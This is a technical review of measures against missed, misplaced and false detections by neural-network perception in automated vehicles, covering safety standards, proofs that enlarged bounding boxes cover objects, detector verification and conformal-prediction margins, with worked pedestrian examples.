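# Reducing Unsafe Outputs of Neural Network Perception Models: Measures and the Evidence That They Work

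## What an output insufficiency is and where it can be prevented

Automated vehicles and driver assistance systems use neural networks to turn data from cameras, radar and laser scanners (lidar) into a list of the objects around them. The networks learn this task from labelled examples, and they make mistakes even when the computer running them works as designed. For example, they may miss a pedestrian, report a position that is half a metre off, or list a car that is not there. Safety engineers call such an output an *output insufficiency*. They have many measures meant to make these outputs rarer or stop them from affecting the brakes and steering, but the evidence is much stronger for some measures than for others.

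### A missed pedestrian

A car with a forward-facing camera is driving through a town at 50 km/h at dusk when a woman in a dark coat steps out from behind a parked van. The camera delivers 30 images a second. The detection network computes candidate boxes from each image. These are rectangles, each with a class label such as "pedestrian" or "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software then discards every candidate whose score is below a fixed threshold, merges boxes that overlap heavily, and passes the rest to the planner, the program that decides whether to brake.

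The network may produce no candidate box for the woman, or it may produce one with a score of 0.45, which a threshold of 0.5 then removes. Either way the planner receives nothing, and engineers call the error a false negative, or miss. If the box is kept but ends at her knees, that is a position error. If the label reads "cyclist", that is a classification error, and the planner may predict the wrong path for her. In a false positive, or false alarm, the network reports a pedestrian where there is only a poster, and the car brakes hard with a lorry close behind. A threshold of 0.4 would have kept the woman's box, but it would also have let through more false positives.

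One missed image rarely matters. At 50 km/h the car covers about 46 centimetres between images, and slightly harder braking makes up for so short a delay. Thirty missed images in a row delay detection by a full second, during which the car travels almost 14 metres. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, therefore base their error model on patterns of errors over time. They specify the hazard as such a pattern, for instance the total time an obstacle goes undetected during an approach, in one stretch or several. A miss rate per image is hard to interpret without knowing whether the misses cluster.

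### The causal chain

ISO 21448, the international standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), defines the terms for such cases and describes a chain of causes (ISO, 2022).

The chain starts with a *functional insufficiency*, a weakness in a component or in its specification. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give an example of each: a detector that finds too few obstacles, and a specified detection range that is too short for the roads in question. The weakness leads to an output insufficiency, in this case the missing box, only when a *triggering condition* activates it. Here that condition is the combination of dusk, a dark coat and a van that hides half the body. Alone or together with errors from other components, the output insufficiency contributes to *hazardous behaviour* of the vehicle, which fails to brake. Harm follows only if someone is in the way and no one regains control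 in time.

In ISO's example, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The weakness is inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever about the sign and the situation at that moment led to the mistake.

The chain of events leading to unsafe behaviour can stop at any step. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an unfamiliar sign that orders drivers to stop. If the network fails to recognise the sign, the car may drive on. If it confuses the sign with another that also means stop, the output is wrong but the car still stops.

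Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the supplier Bosch, add the source of the weakness to the front of the chain, such as a training set without signs of that kind. They do this because the same missed sign can have quite different sources, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. If a pattern stuck on the sign makes the network miss it, training on manipulated images may help. If the design of the sign is new, the network needs new data, or the car needs a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs.

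### Broken parts, and working parts that fall short

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from *malfunctioning* electronics, according to the scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*. A fault in this sense means that a part did something other than what it was supposed to do, as when a flipped bit in the car's memory erases the woman's box or a division by zero crashes the detector. The dusk case involved no such fault. The network computed exactly the function it had learned in training, but that function was not good enough.

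The difference between faults and functional insufficiencies matters for the choice of measures. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that established software safety methods still suit the platforms on which a model trains and runs, but are poorly suited to preventing or detecting errors caused by the model's own limits. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as a kind of systematic fault, but keeps them separate because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) makes the same distinction and places missed objects and "ghost" objects under ISO 21448.

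The introduction to ISO 21448 names machine learning, and a table there puts the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms within the standard's scope. The 2022 text lacks detail on how to deal with them, however, and there is some confusion about whether the standard covers neural networks. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks, but that doesn't put them outside ISO 21448's scope.

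ISO supplied some of that detail in December 2024 with *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, known as ISO/PAS 8800, a "publicly available specification" that is a step short of a full international standard. It extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI components and ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. It also covers functions that do not depend on awareness of the situation, such as an engine controller tuned by AI, which are outside the scope of ISO 21448. The additions include a causal model of AI errors, a method for deriving safety requirements, guidance on managing data, and a clause on restricting output insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 does not set detailed requirements for an acceptable product. ISO says the applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast, so each project has to construct its own safety argument.

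The 2024 text is still the published edition as of December 2026, but ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and abandoned two preliminary projects for a version in parts. On 7 October 2026 it began two new projects, both meant to become full international standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* covers definitions and concepts, and *Part 2* covers general requirements. Later parts are planned to cover particular methods such as machine learning. The new scope statements refer to "AI errors" where the 2024 text lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, so the terminology may change again. ISO also began a technical report in June 2026 on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases, and its revision of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the working-draft stage in July.

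### Why a better overlap score can be a worse box

Developers usually score the position of a box by its *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0.

Say the true box around the woman is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, an area of 4,000 pixels. A predicted box of the same size is 8 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 32 × 100 = 3,200 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,200 = 4,800 pixels, so the IoU is 3,200 / 4,800, or 0.67. The table compares this box with two others.

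| Predicted box | Shared area | Combined area | IoU | Share of the true box covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right size, 8 pixels too far right | 3,200 | 4,800 | 0.67 | 80% |
| Right width, but ends 20 pixels above her feet | 3,200 | 4,000 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 60 by 120 pixels, centred on her | 4,000 | 7,200 | 0.56 | 100% |

The box that leaves out the feet has the best score but may well be the most dangerous of the three. Many camera systems estimate distance from the point where the bottom of the box meets the road. For a person 1.7 metres tall and a camera 1.4 metres above a flat road, the missing 20 pixels make the estimated distance about a third too long, for example 22 metres instead of 17. The oversized box has the worst score, but it contains the whole person and tends to cause early braking. A benchmark that accepts only boxes with an IoU above 0.6 would count it as a miss.

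IoU penalises both oversized and undersized boxes, but the two errors are not equivalent for a planner. An oversized box can stop the car for someone standing safely on the pavement. An engineer can choose to accept such unnecessary stops, and a theorem gives how much a box must be enlarged, for a guaranteed IoU, to be certain to contain the person.

Burton similarly criticizes the usual summary scores for detectors, which are based on precision (the share of reports that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects reported). Misses tend to be more dangerous than false alarms and harder to catch afterwards, so a detector with few misses and some scattered false alarms may be preferable to one that spreads its errors evenly between the two.

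### How often is too often

The requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to test. Burton notes that it doesn't specify what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and with how much of the body hidden the detector must succeed, or how many errors in a row the system can tolerate. The paper's worked example requires correct detection of each pedestrian within a critical range, within any sequence of *N* images, and with deviations small enough to avoid a collision. Each project must set the numbers itself.

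Such a requirement has two halves. The assumption *A(i)* describes the inputs *i* for which it holds, for example that a person stands within 40 metres and is at least half visible. The guarantee *G* describes what the output must then satisfy. Ideally *G* would hold for every input that meets *A*, but nobody can prove that for camera images of open roads. Burton therefore states the acceptance criterion as a probability over the operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and speeds in which the system is meant to work:

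$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i,M(i))} P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} P(i)} \;\geq\; AC$$

Here *M(i)* is the system's output, *P(i)* is the probability that input *i* occurs in the operational design domain, and *AC* is the share of relevant inputs on which the guarantee must hold. With *AC* at 0.9999, the system may violate its requirement on one relevant input in 10,000. ISO's definition of an acceptance criterion also allows qualitative criteria, or limits such as one accident per given number of kilometres.

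Testers do not know *P*, so they count violations in a sample and divide by the number of relevant inputs, which treats every test input as equally likely. Suppose a detector violates its guarantee on 1 in 10,000 daylight images and on 1 in 100 images from wet nights. If wet nights make up 1 per cent of the test set, the measured rate is about 2 in 10,000. If they make up 10 per cent of real driving, the same detector's actual rate is about 11 in 10,000.

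Reweighting the sample would correct this for wet nights and any other condition that someone had counted, but no list of conditions can be complete, as Abrecht and colleagues explain. A description of the domain in terms of weather, road layout and traffic is necessarily coarse, while the possible combinations at the pixel level are practically infinite. Rare events make up a long tail that no finite data set covers, and a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much as a frequent mild one. The world also changes after data collection ends. For example, developers had not foreseen the electric scooter, and many data sets lacked it, so a detector would generally label its rider a pedestrian. Cameras also age. For these reasons, any measured failure rate is an approximation, and ISO 21448 calls for manufacturers to keep monitoring the system in the field.

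The limit that society cares about, in accidents per kilometre, must also be translated into a limit per image for one component. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already done this. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that no such translation exists for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request.

### Where to intervene

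Burton sorts the remedies by when they act. *Design-time measures* reduce the weaknesses in the model before release. *Operation-time measures* keep the remaining errors from becoming unsafe actions on the road. A table in the paper applies this to pedestrian detection and pairs each class of error with a cause, a measure and a metric. Slightly simplified, it reads:

| Error | Weakness and its cause | Design-time measure (metric) | Operation-time measure (metric) |
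|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Poor generalisation, from incomplete specification and too little human checking | Balanced training set (coverage of the modelled operating domain) | None |
| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence, from uncalibrated scores | Temperature scaling (remaining error rate, remaining accuracy rate) | None |
| Miss | Lack of robustness to small changes in the input | Adversarial training (robustness to perturbations) | Robustness certificates (size of perturbation certified) |
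| Miss | Poor generalisation, from the same causes as in the first row | Balanced training set (coverage of the modelled operating domain) | Comparison with other sensor data (diagnostic coverage) |
| False alarm | Spurious correlations in the training data | Changes to the training set (separation of concepts inside the model) | Checks on the output (diagnostic coverage) |
| False alarm | Poor generalisation, after a shift between training data and operation | None | Out-of-distribution detection (diagnostic coverage) |

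Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The remaining error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong and still pass the confidence threshold. Adversarial training also trains the network on images deliberately altered to fool it. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous errors of a given kind that a measure catches during operation.

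The table is an engineer's analysis and contains no measured values. Most of its design-time metrics also measure safety only indirectly. For instance, coverage of the operating domain measures whether the training data include wet nights, but someone still has to show that this affects whether the network finds pedestrians on wet nights. Burton explicitly asks researchers to make this link by demonstrating that a proposed method lowers the overall rate of safety-related failures as well as improving some property of the model.

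Measures against output insufficiencies can be applied at stages from the training data to operation on the road. A draft of ISO/PAS 8800 that ISO circulated in August 2024 has headings for much the same measures, including robust learning, data augmentation, confidence calibration, redundancy and monitoring.

**Data and training** come first. Training on more images of people half hidden by vans at dusk addresses the weakness directly. This only works for conditions that somebody has identified, and the last row of the table has no design-time entry.

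Developers can also prevent insufficiencies at the **output** by lowering the confidence threshold, calibrating the scores or enlarging every box by a margin. These changes leave the network as it is and trade one kind of error for another, so their value depends on how the system handles the extra false alarms. Burton notes that filters against false alarms can reach high diagnostic coverage. With such a filter, developers can tune the detector to miss fewer objects and let the filter handle the additional false alarms.

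**A second channel** matters most for misses. A check on the detector's output can only examine the boxes the detector produced, so it has nothing to examine when a pedestrian is missed. Burton warns that there may be no effective operation-time measure for misses. One way round this is to compare the output with an independent source, such as radar echoes from a region where the camera network detects nothing. In ISO's terms, the detector's weakness is a *single-point* insufficiency in a car that relies on the camera alone, because it leads directly to hazardous behaviour. Adding a capable radar makes it a *multiple-point* insufficiency, which leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with a weakness elsewhere. How much the radar helps depends on whether it fails in the same conditions as the camera detector.

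**A runtime monitor** checks whether the detector's output can be trusted at a given moment. It may test whether the image resembles the training data, or whether a pedestrian's position changes at a feasible speed from one image to the next. If a detector makes 100 dangerous errors of one kind in a million images, a monitor with a diagnostic coverage of 90 per cent for that kind catches 90 and misses 10. Diagnostic coverage should be reported with the share of good outputs that the monitor rejects, because a monitor that rejected every output would have perfect coverage but make the car unusable.

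The remaining option is to restrict **the operating conditions**, which does not require a better detector. At 30 km/h the car from the dusk example travels about 8 metres in a second of missed images, compared with 14 at 50 km/h. If a manufacturer slows the vehicle in bad weather or excludes some roads and hours, the detector's requirements can be less strict, but the system is available less often. Burton expects that for many applications no convincing safety argument will be possible without such restrictions.

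## Proofs that a margin covers the object

Developers can make up for imprecise boxes by enlarging every box by a fixed factor before it reaches the planner. The theorem that gives this factor holds for any detector and any scene if the boxes meet a minimum IoU, but that minimum is hard to establish.

### A factor measured on training data

*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) defines the detection of a pedestrian as safe if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box. The definition assumes that the planner never drives into a predicted box and treats everything outside it as free road. It classes the oversized box around the woman in the dark coat as safe and the box that leaves out her feet as unsafe.

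The best detector on COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, scored 78.5 per cent at the time, so detectors were far from predicting perfect boxes. The researchers instead put a small program called the safety post-processor between the detector and the planner. Its settings come from the training data. For each predicted box that fails to contain its label, developers compute how much wider and taller the box would have to be to contain it. In the paper's example, one box must be 1.9 times as wide, another 1.8 times as wide and 1.2 times as high, and a third is already large enough. The post-processor stores the largest factor for each dimension, so on the road it makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. A box of 40 by 100 pixels becomes 76 by 120.

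This margin covers the worst error in the training images, but the detector may make a worse one on the road. Developers can get a statistical guarantee by setting the margin from separate calibration data. They can also calculate the worst error that is geometrically possible for a given IoU.

### The worst case

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, did the geometric calculation. Suppose the IoU of the predicted box and the true box is at least *a*, and both boxes have horizontal and vertical sides. The post-processor multiplies the width and height of the predicted box by *k* and leaves its centre where it is. The smallest factor that always makes the box cover the object is

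$$k = \frac{2-a}{a}$$

The proof has four steps.

1. The predicted and true boxes together cover at least the area of the true box. Their shared area is at least *a* times that combined area, so it is also at least *a* times the area of the true box.
2. The shared area is a rectangle inside the true box. Divide the true width by the shared width, and the true height by the shared height. Both ratios are at least 1, and their product is at most 1/*a*, so neither ratio can exceed 1/*a*. With *a* = 0.5, the true box may be twice as wide as the shared rectangle or twice as high, but not both.
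3. Call the shared width *s*. The true width is at most *s*/*a*, so at most *s*/*a* − *s* is missing. In the worst case all of it is missing on one side. Enlargement about the centre moves both edges equally, so the half-width has to grow from *s*/2 to *s*/2 + *s*/*a* − *s*. Dividing the new half-width by the old one gives 2/*a* − 1, which equals (2 − *a*)/*a*. The same holds for the height.
4. The predicted box contains the shared rectangle. If both grow by the same factor about their own centres, the predicted box still contains the shared rectangle, which by now covers the true box.

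No smaller enlargement factor covers the object in every case. If a predicted box has the correct height and left edge but covers only a share *a* of the true width, its IoU is exactly *a*. Its right edge then reaches the object's right edge only when the factor is at least (2 − *a*)/*a*.

If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, a predicted box with an IoU of 0.5 can cover only her left half. This box is 20 pixels wide, and its right edge has to move another 20 pixels to cover her. Because the box is enlarged about its centre, its half-width must grow from 10 to 30 pixels, a factor of 3. The same factor applies to the height, which was already correct, so the final box measures 60 by 300 pixels. With an IoU of 0.9, the worst box is 36 pixels wide. Its half-width must grow from 18 to 22 pixels, a factor of 1.22, and the final box measures about 44 by 122 pixels.

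The box that ended 20 pixels above the woman's feet, with an IoU of 0.80, is another worst case. The theorem gives a factor of 1.5, and the enlarged box ends exactly at her feet. It is now safe by the 2021 definition, but its IoU drops to 0.56. For the box that was 8 pixels too far right, with an IoU of 0.67, the theorem gives a factor of 2 where 1.4 would have been enough.

Developers can also use the formula in reverse. If the planner can tolerate boxes enlarged by a factor *k*, the detector needs an IoU of at least 2/(1 + *k*). A factor of 1.5 requires 0.80, and a factor of 1.1 requires 0.95.

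### Sharing the margin with the planner

Planners usually keep some distance from every object anyway, and a car that adds this distance to a full enlargement is more cautious than it has to be. Schuster and colleagues therefore subtract the planner's share. A buffer of *X* metres on each side of a box *W* metres wide has the same effect as adding 2*X*/*W* to the enlargement factor. The post-processor has to supply only the rest, and it never shrinks a box:

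$$k_{\text{rest}} = \max\left(k - \frac{2X}{W_{\max}},\; 1\right)$$

The formula uses the greatest possible width because a fixed buffer is proportionally smaller for a wider object. The paper takes the largest car under German law to be 2.5 metres wide and 7 metres long. Such a car looks widest, at 7.43 metres, when its diagonal lies across the line of sight. With an IoU of 0.5 and a buffer of 50 centimetres, the remaining factor is 3 − 1/7.43, or 2.87.

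At an IoU of 0.9, a buffer of about 0.82 metres is sufficient without enlarging the box. At 0.5, the same formula requires 7.43 metres on each side of the car, so a half-metre buffer hardly helps a detector whose boxes may be that poor. The calculation assumes flat ground and a known maximum width for each class of object.

### Proved and measured factors

To compare the theorem with real detector errors, Schuster and colleagues used YOLOv5s, a small detector pretrained on COCO, and images from the driving simulator CARLA. The data set had 208 test images and 820 training images, which they split into 738 for training and 82 for validation. They ran the detector on the training data and measured how much wider each predicted car box had to be to cover its label. They repeated this for boxes above each of nine IoU thresholds, six of which appear here.

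| Minimum IoU | Proved factor | Largest measured | Mean measured | Standard deviation | Mean plus six standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.00 | 4.40 | 1.083 | 0.176 | 2.141 |
| 0.3 | 5.67 | 2.36 | 1.078 | 0.130 | 1.857 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.075 | 0.118 | 1.780 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.057 | 0.078 | 1.524 |
| 0.8 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.044 | 0.058 | 1.389 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.023 | 0.030 | 1.202 |

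Every measured value is below the proved one, as it must be. At an IoU of 0.5, the average box needs to be only 7.5 per cent wider, while the proved factor would triple its width. But a measured box can come close to the worst case. Among boxes with an IoU of at least 0.8, one needed a factor of 1.44, and the proved limit is 1.5.

The last column shows that margins based on averages can be too small. At every threshold up to 0.8, at least one car in the training data needed a factor more than six standard deviations above the mean. Most factors are close to 1 and a few are very large, so the standard deviation does not predict the extremes well. The paper cites Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and limits the share of boxes beyond six standard deviations to 2.78 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would require 100 standard deviations. At an IoU of 0.5 that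 means a factor of 12.9, more than four times the proved factor.

These measurements come from the detector's simulated training images and cover only car widths. They give a rough idea of how much larger than necessary the theorem's margin is for an ordinary box, but the theorem doesn't depend on them.

### An argument checked by machine

A factor measured on training data needs a further argument before anyone can rely on it on the road. Cheng and colleagues first drew theirs as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which links a safety goal to the claims and evidence behind it. The goal was that enlarged boxes cover the pedestrian everywhere in the operational design domain, and it had two premises:

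- **Coverage:** on every training image, the enlarged box covers the label.
- **Generalisation:** the training data is a faithful approximation of the operational design domain.

They then translated the diagram into formal logic and checked it with PVS, an interactive theorem prover. PVS accepts a conclusion only if every step follows from the stated premises. They read "faithful approximation" very strictly, so that whatever holds for the detector's output on the training images also holds on the road. Even so, the goal did not follow, and they had to add two more premises:

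- **Label accuracy:** on every training image, the label contains the actual pedestrian.
- **Transitivity:** if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

The post-processor is set to cover the rectangle that an annotator drew, but a pedestrian's arm may lie outside that rectangle. Once the argument also states that the labels are accurate and that covering is transitive, PVS can prove that the enlarged box covers the pedestrian on every training image. The generalisation premise extends this result to the road. Transitivity is obvious to a human reader, but label accuracy is a substantive claim that the diagram had left out.

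This claim is also often false. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) shows examples of missing and misaligned box labels in all four data sets it examines. A misaligned label can make the measured factor too small, and a missing label leaves the pedestrian out of the measurement.

Cheng and colleagues call their generalisation premise extremely strong and chose it to keep the example simple. Taken literally, it is even stronger than that, because the PVS version applies to every function that assigns a box to an image. One such function assigns box A to all training images and box B to all other images, so "the assigned box is A" is true throughout the training set and false for every new image. The premise can therefore hold only if every image the car will record is already in the training set. The proof is valid, but it gives no reason to expect that a factor of 1.9 will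 be enough on a new street.

Some engineers assign a degree of confidence to each premise of a safety argument and combine the values with Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for merging evidence from different sources. With 100 per cent confidence in coverage and generalisation, this calculation could give 100 per cent confidence in the goal, even though the goal can still be false because the labels may be wrong. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such a combined score is at best an upper bound on the confidence in the goal. The calculation cannot show how far below that bound the justified confidence lies, because it leaves out the premise that the labels are correct.

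### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem does not help with misses, which leave the post-processor no box to enlarge. It helps little with very poor boxes, because the enlargement factor is already 19 at an IoU of 0.1 and grows without limit as the IoU approaches zero. Schuster and colleagues restrict their result to imprecise boxes and leave misses and ghost objects to later work. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) considers the post-processor for aircraft collision avoidance, where misses and inaccurate boxes both contribute to the hazard. It warns that the post-processor may not be enough to assure safety in a single-channel system.

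The minimum IoU must also hold in operation, where it cannot be measured because there are no labels. A high average IoU on a test set is not enough, because the theorem requires every box to meet the minimum. If 1 box in 1,000 falls below it, the theorem does not guarantee coverage for that box, although the enlarged box may still cover the object.

Large boxes can also make a usable lane look blocked. Tripling the box around a car 1.8 metres wide adds 1.8 metres on each side. If the car is parked right beside a lane 3.5 metres wide, this leaves 1.7 metres of the lane, too little for a car of the same width to pass. If the system estimates distance from the bottom edge of the box, enlargement also makes objects seem closer. When the detector draws a perfect box around the woman 17 metres away and the post-processor triples it, the bottom edge moves so far down the image that she appears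 to be less than 8 metres away, and the approaching car may brake hard for no reason.

A project can avoid such large boxes by requiring an IoU of 0.9, but it then has to show that the detector always achieves this. A requirement of 0.5 is easier to meet, but the boxes may then be too large for the car to drive down an ordinary street. The theorem quantifies this trade-off exactly.

### Boxes in three dimensions

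A planner needs to know where an object is on the road, and a predicted box that covers the object in the image may still put it in the wrong place. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that a large predicted 3D box can cover the true box in the camera's view and yet be farther away. They therefore require the predicted box to cover the object from the vehicle's point of view and to be no farther away than the object. It need not cover the back of the object, because the vehicle would hit the front.

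They check the requirement in two projections. In the camera's view, the predicted rectangle must contain the true one. In the view from above, the predicted box's nearest corner must be at least as close to the vehicle as the true box's nearest corner, and the front sides of the two boxes must not cross. To score partial failures, they replace IoU with intersection over ground truth, the share of the true box that the prediction covers. This score doesn't penalise oversized boxes, so they also keep the usual accuracy measures.

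Among several leading detectors, the more accurate ones did not always get a higher safety score. Liao and colleagues also built the score into the training of FCOS3D, a camera-based detector. On a small version of the nuScenes driving data and on simulated parking scenes, the safety score rose while accuracy stayed about the same. These results are experimental and do not guarantee the safety of any particular box. The analysis also assumes perfect labels and one prediction for every object, so it too leaves out missed objects.

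The 2022 theorem extends to three dimensions if the boxes are parallel to each other. With volume in place of area, there are three ratios of at least 1 whose product is at most 1/*a*. None can exceed 1/*a*, so the factor is still (2 − *a*)/*a*. But 3D detectors also predict which way a vehicle is facing. If they get the angle wrong, the boxes are no longer parallel and the proof does not apply.

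A guarantee that an enlarged box contains the object can be lost if non-maximum suppression runs after the enlargement. This step reduces heavily overlapping boxes to the one with the highest score, so it may delete the box that provably contains the object and keep a higher-scoring neighbour. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020), an earlier work by Cheng, shows this problem and replaces suppression with "non-max-inclusion", which guarantees that a box containing the whole object remains. In the later 2D work, the enlargement comes after suppression, so the minimum IoU has to hold for the box that survives.

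### Proofs about the detector itself

Formal verification can guarantee a minimum IoU, but so far only within narrow limits. A verifier starts from one image with a known true box and a set of disturbances, such as all noise up to a certain strength. It then calculates bounds on the network's output that hold for the entire set.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, did this for a network that locates a runway during landing. They use an existing verifier to calculate an interval for each edge of the predicted box, then find the lowest IoU that any box within these intervals can have. A simple method bounds the shared area and the combined area separately, but the resulting IoU is often far too low because no single box has both the smallest shared area and the largest combined area. Their method instead relies on IoU rising whenever an edge moves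 towards the true edge, wherever the other edges are. The lowest IoU therefore occurs with every edge at one end of its interval, which leaves at most 16 boxes to check.

They tested 40 synthetic images of the approach to one airport in Reykjavík and required an IoU of at least 0.5. For noise of strength 0.0004, their method certified 97.2 per cent of the boxes, compared with 25.0 per cent for the simple method. When the noise was twice as strong, their method certified 27.8 per cent and the simple method certified none. By the theorem, tripling the size of a certified box is enough to cover the runway for every disturbance in the set.

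The disturbances are tiny, though. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The network has only three convolutional layers and always outputs one box, and its output became unstable when the aircraft was far from the runway. Most importantly, the proof covers only disturbed versions of labelled images, so it gives no minimum IoU for runways or streets that have not been photographed and labelled.

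Two other works calculate the same kind of bound for different disturbances. *COMMIT* (2024) covers 3D boxes from systems that combine several sensors. Its algorithm divides the smallest possible shared volume by the largest possible combined volume, which is safe but may be pessimistic for the reason Cohen and colleagues found. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) considers a trained model whose outputs shift slightly when engineers implement it for an aircraft. For example, a predicted box might measure 36 by 95 pixels and share a corner with a true box of 40 by 100. If the predicted box's width and height can each shrink by one pixel, the guaranteed IoU falls from 0.855 to 0.82, and the enlargement factor rises from 1.34 to 1.43.

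Verifiers have since handled standard detectors such as SSD and YOLOv3 on images with a single object, but *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) describes certified defences for object detection as still at an early stage. They attribute the difficulty to the matching of boxes by IoU, non-maximum suppression and the prediction of box coordinates. Their detector limits how much a disturbance to the image can change the class scores, but it does not constrain the part that predicts the coordinates, so it does not guarantee where a box will be.

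Some verifiers now address missed objects, which the enlargement theorem leaves out. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) included a benchmark on a shrunken version of the detector YOLOv2. Tools had to prove that at least one box would still report the object with sufficient confidence under any disturbance of limited size. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved this in 66 of 72 cases, two others in 64 each, and a deliberately simple one in 8. But the images measure only 52 by 52 pixels, and a full-HD camera image has more than 700 times as many pixels. The proofs also cover only the network's raw output, so suppression could still delete the box.

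Verifiers can have bugs too. No tool lost points for a wrong answer on the YOLO benchmark. Across all 3,373 cases in the competition's regular track, however, NeuralSAT (one of the tools with 64 proofs) gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. The organisers' long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that others can check.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, 2026) include the suppression step and report that their method works on YOLO models of practical size. They estimate the range of the network's outputs under randomly distributed disturbances, formally verify that suppression keeps the object for every output in that range, and then refine the estimate. The method handles larger models but gives a weaker guarantee. The object stays detected with a certain probability under the chosen distribution,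 so a rare disturbance may still make it disappear.

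## Statistical guarantees from calibration data

Developers who accept a stated failure rate, such as 1 box in 10, can use much smaller margins than the worst case requires. They measure the detector's errors on labelled images kept out of training, and set the margin or the confidence threshold from those errors. A theorem then limits how often that margin or threshold fails on new images. The theorem holds for any network, but it limits only the average failure rate, and only if the new images come from the same conditions as the labelled ones.

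### A margin from measured errors

Developers set the margins with *conformal prediction*, which needs a finished detector and a calibration set of labelled images not used in training. Suppose the set contains 99 pedestrians that the detector found, and the developers want the enlarged box to contain the whole pedestrian at least 90 per cent of the time.

1. For each of the 99 pedestrians, they measure how far each edge of the predicted box falls short of the labelled box. The largest of the four values is the score. The box that ended 20 pixels above the woman's feet scores 20. The box that was 8 pixels too far right scores 8, because its left edge cuts off 8 pixels of her.
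2. They sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Say it is 12 pixels.
3. On the road, the system moves every edge of every predicted box outwards by 12 pixels.

The next pedestrian's box will also have a score, but nobody can measure it without a label. If she is no different from the other 99, her score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The margin fails only if her score is among the 10 highest, which has a probability of 10 per cent.

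For *n* calibration boxes and an accepted error rate *α*, developers take the score at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. The guarantee is then

$$P(\text{the enlarged box contains the true box}) \;\geq\; 1-\alpha$$

This argument does not depend on the network or on how its errors are distributed, so a few very large errors do not invalidate it.

The assumption that the new pedestrian is no different from the others is called *exchangeability*. It means that every order of the 100 boxes is equally likely, which is true if the boxes are independent draws from the same traffic. It fails if the detector was trained on the calibration images, because its errors on those are usually smaller. It also fails if the calibration images show summer and the car drives in snow. Consecutive video images are also a problem, because 100 images of one pedestrian contain little more information than one.

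The 90 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new pedestrians. The true coverage of one particular margin is typically within about 3 percentage points of 90 per cent with 99 calibration boxes, and within 0.3 points with 10,000.

### Four edges, one error budget

Some developers give each edge of the box its own margin. If they let each edge fail 10 per cent of the time, the whole box can fail more often, because different edges may fail on different boxes. In the worst case, no two edges fail on the same box, and 40 per cent of the boxes cut off part of the object. To guarantee 90 per cent for the whole box, the developers have to divide the 10 per cent among the four edges, letting each fail only 2.5 per cent of the time. With 99 calibration boxes, they would take the 98th score for each edge instead of the 90th.

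The split is safe but often too cautious, because a box that is too small may fall short on several edges at once. A single score per box, as in the example above, avoids the split. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) proposed this score and tested it on signals in the French railway network. The test used 3,414 images from videos of 41 lines, with at least five seconds between detections so that the same signal would not keep reappearing. The target was to cover 90 per cent of the signals. With the DiffusionDet detector, separate margins for the four edges covered 96 per cent and made the sides of the boxes 1.88 times as long on average. The single score covered 92 per cent and made the sides 1.53 times as long.

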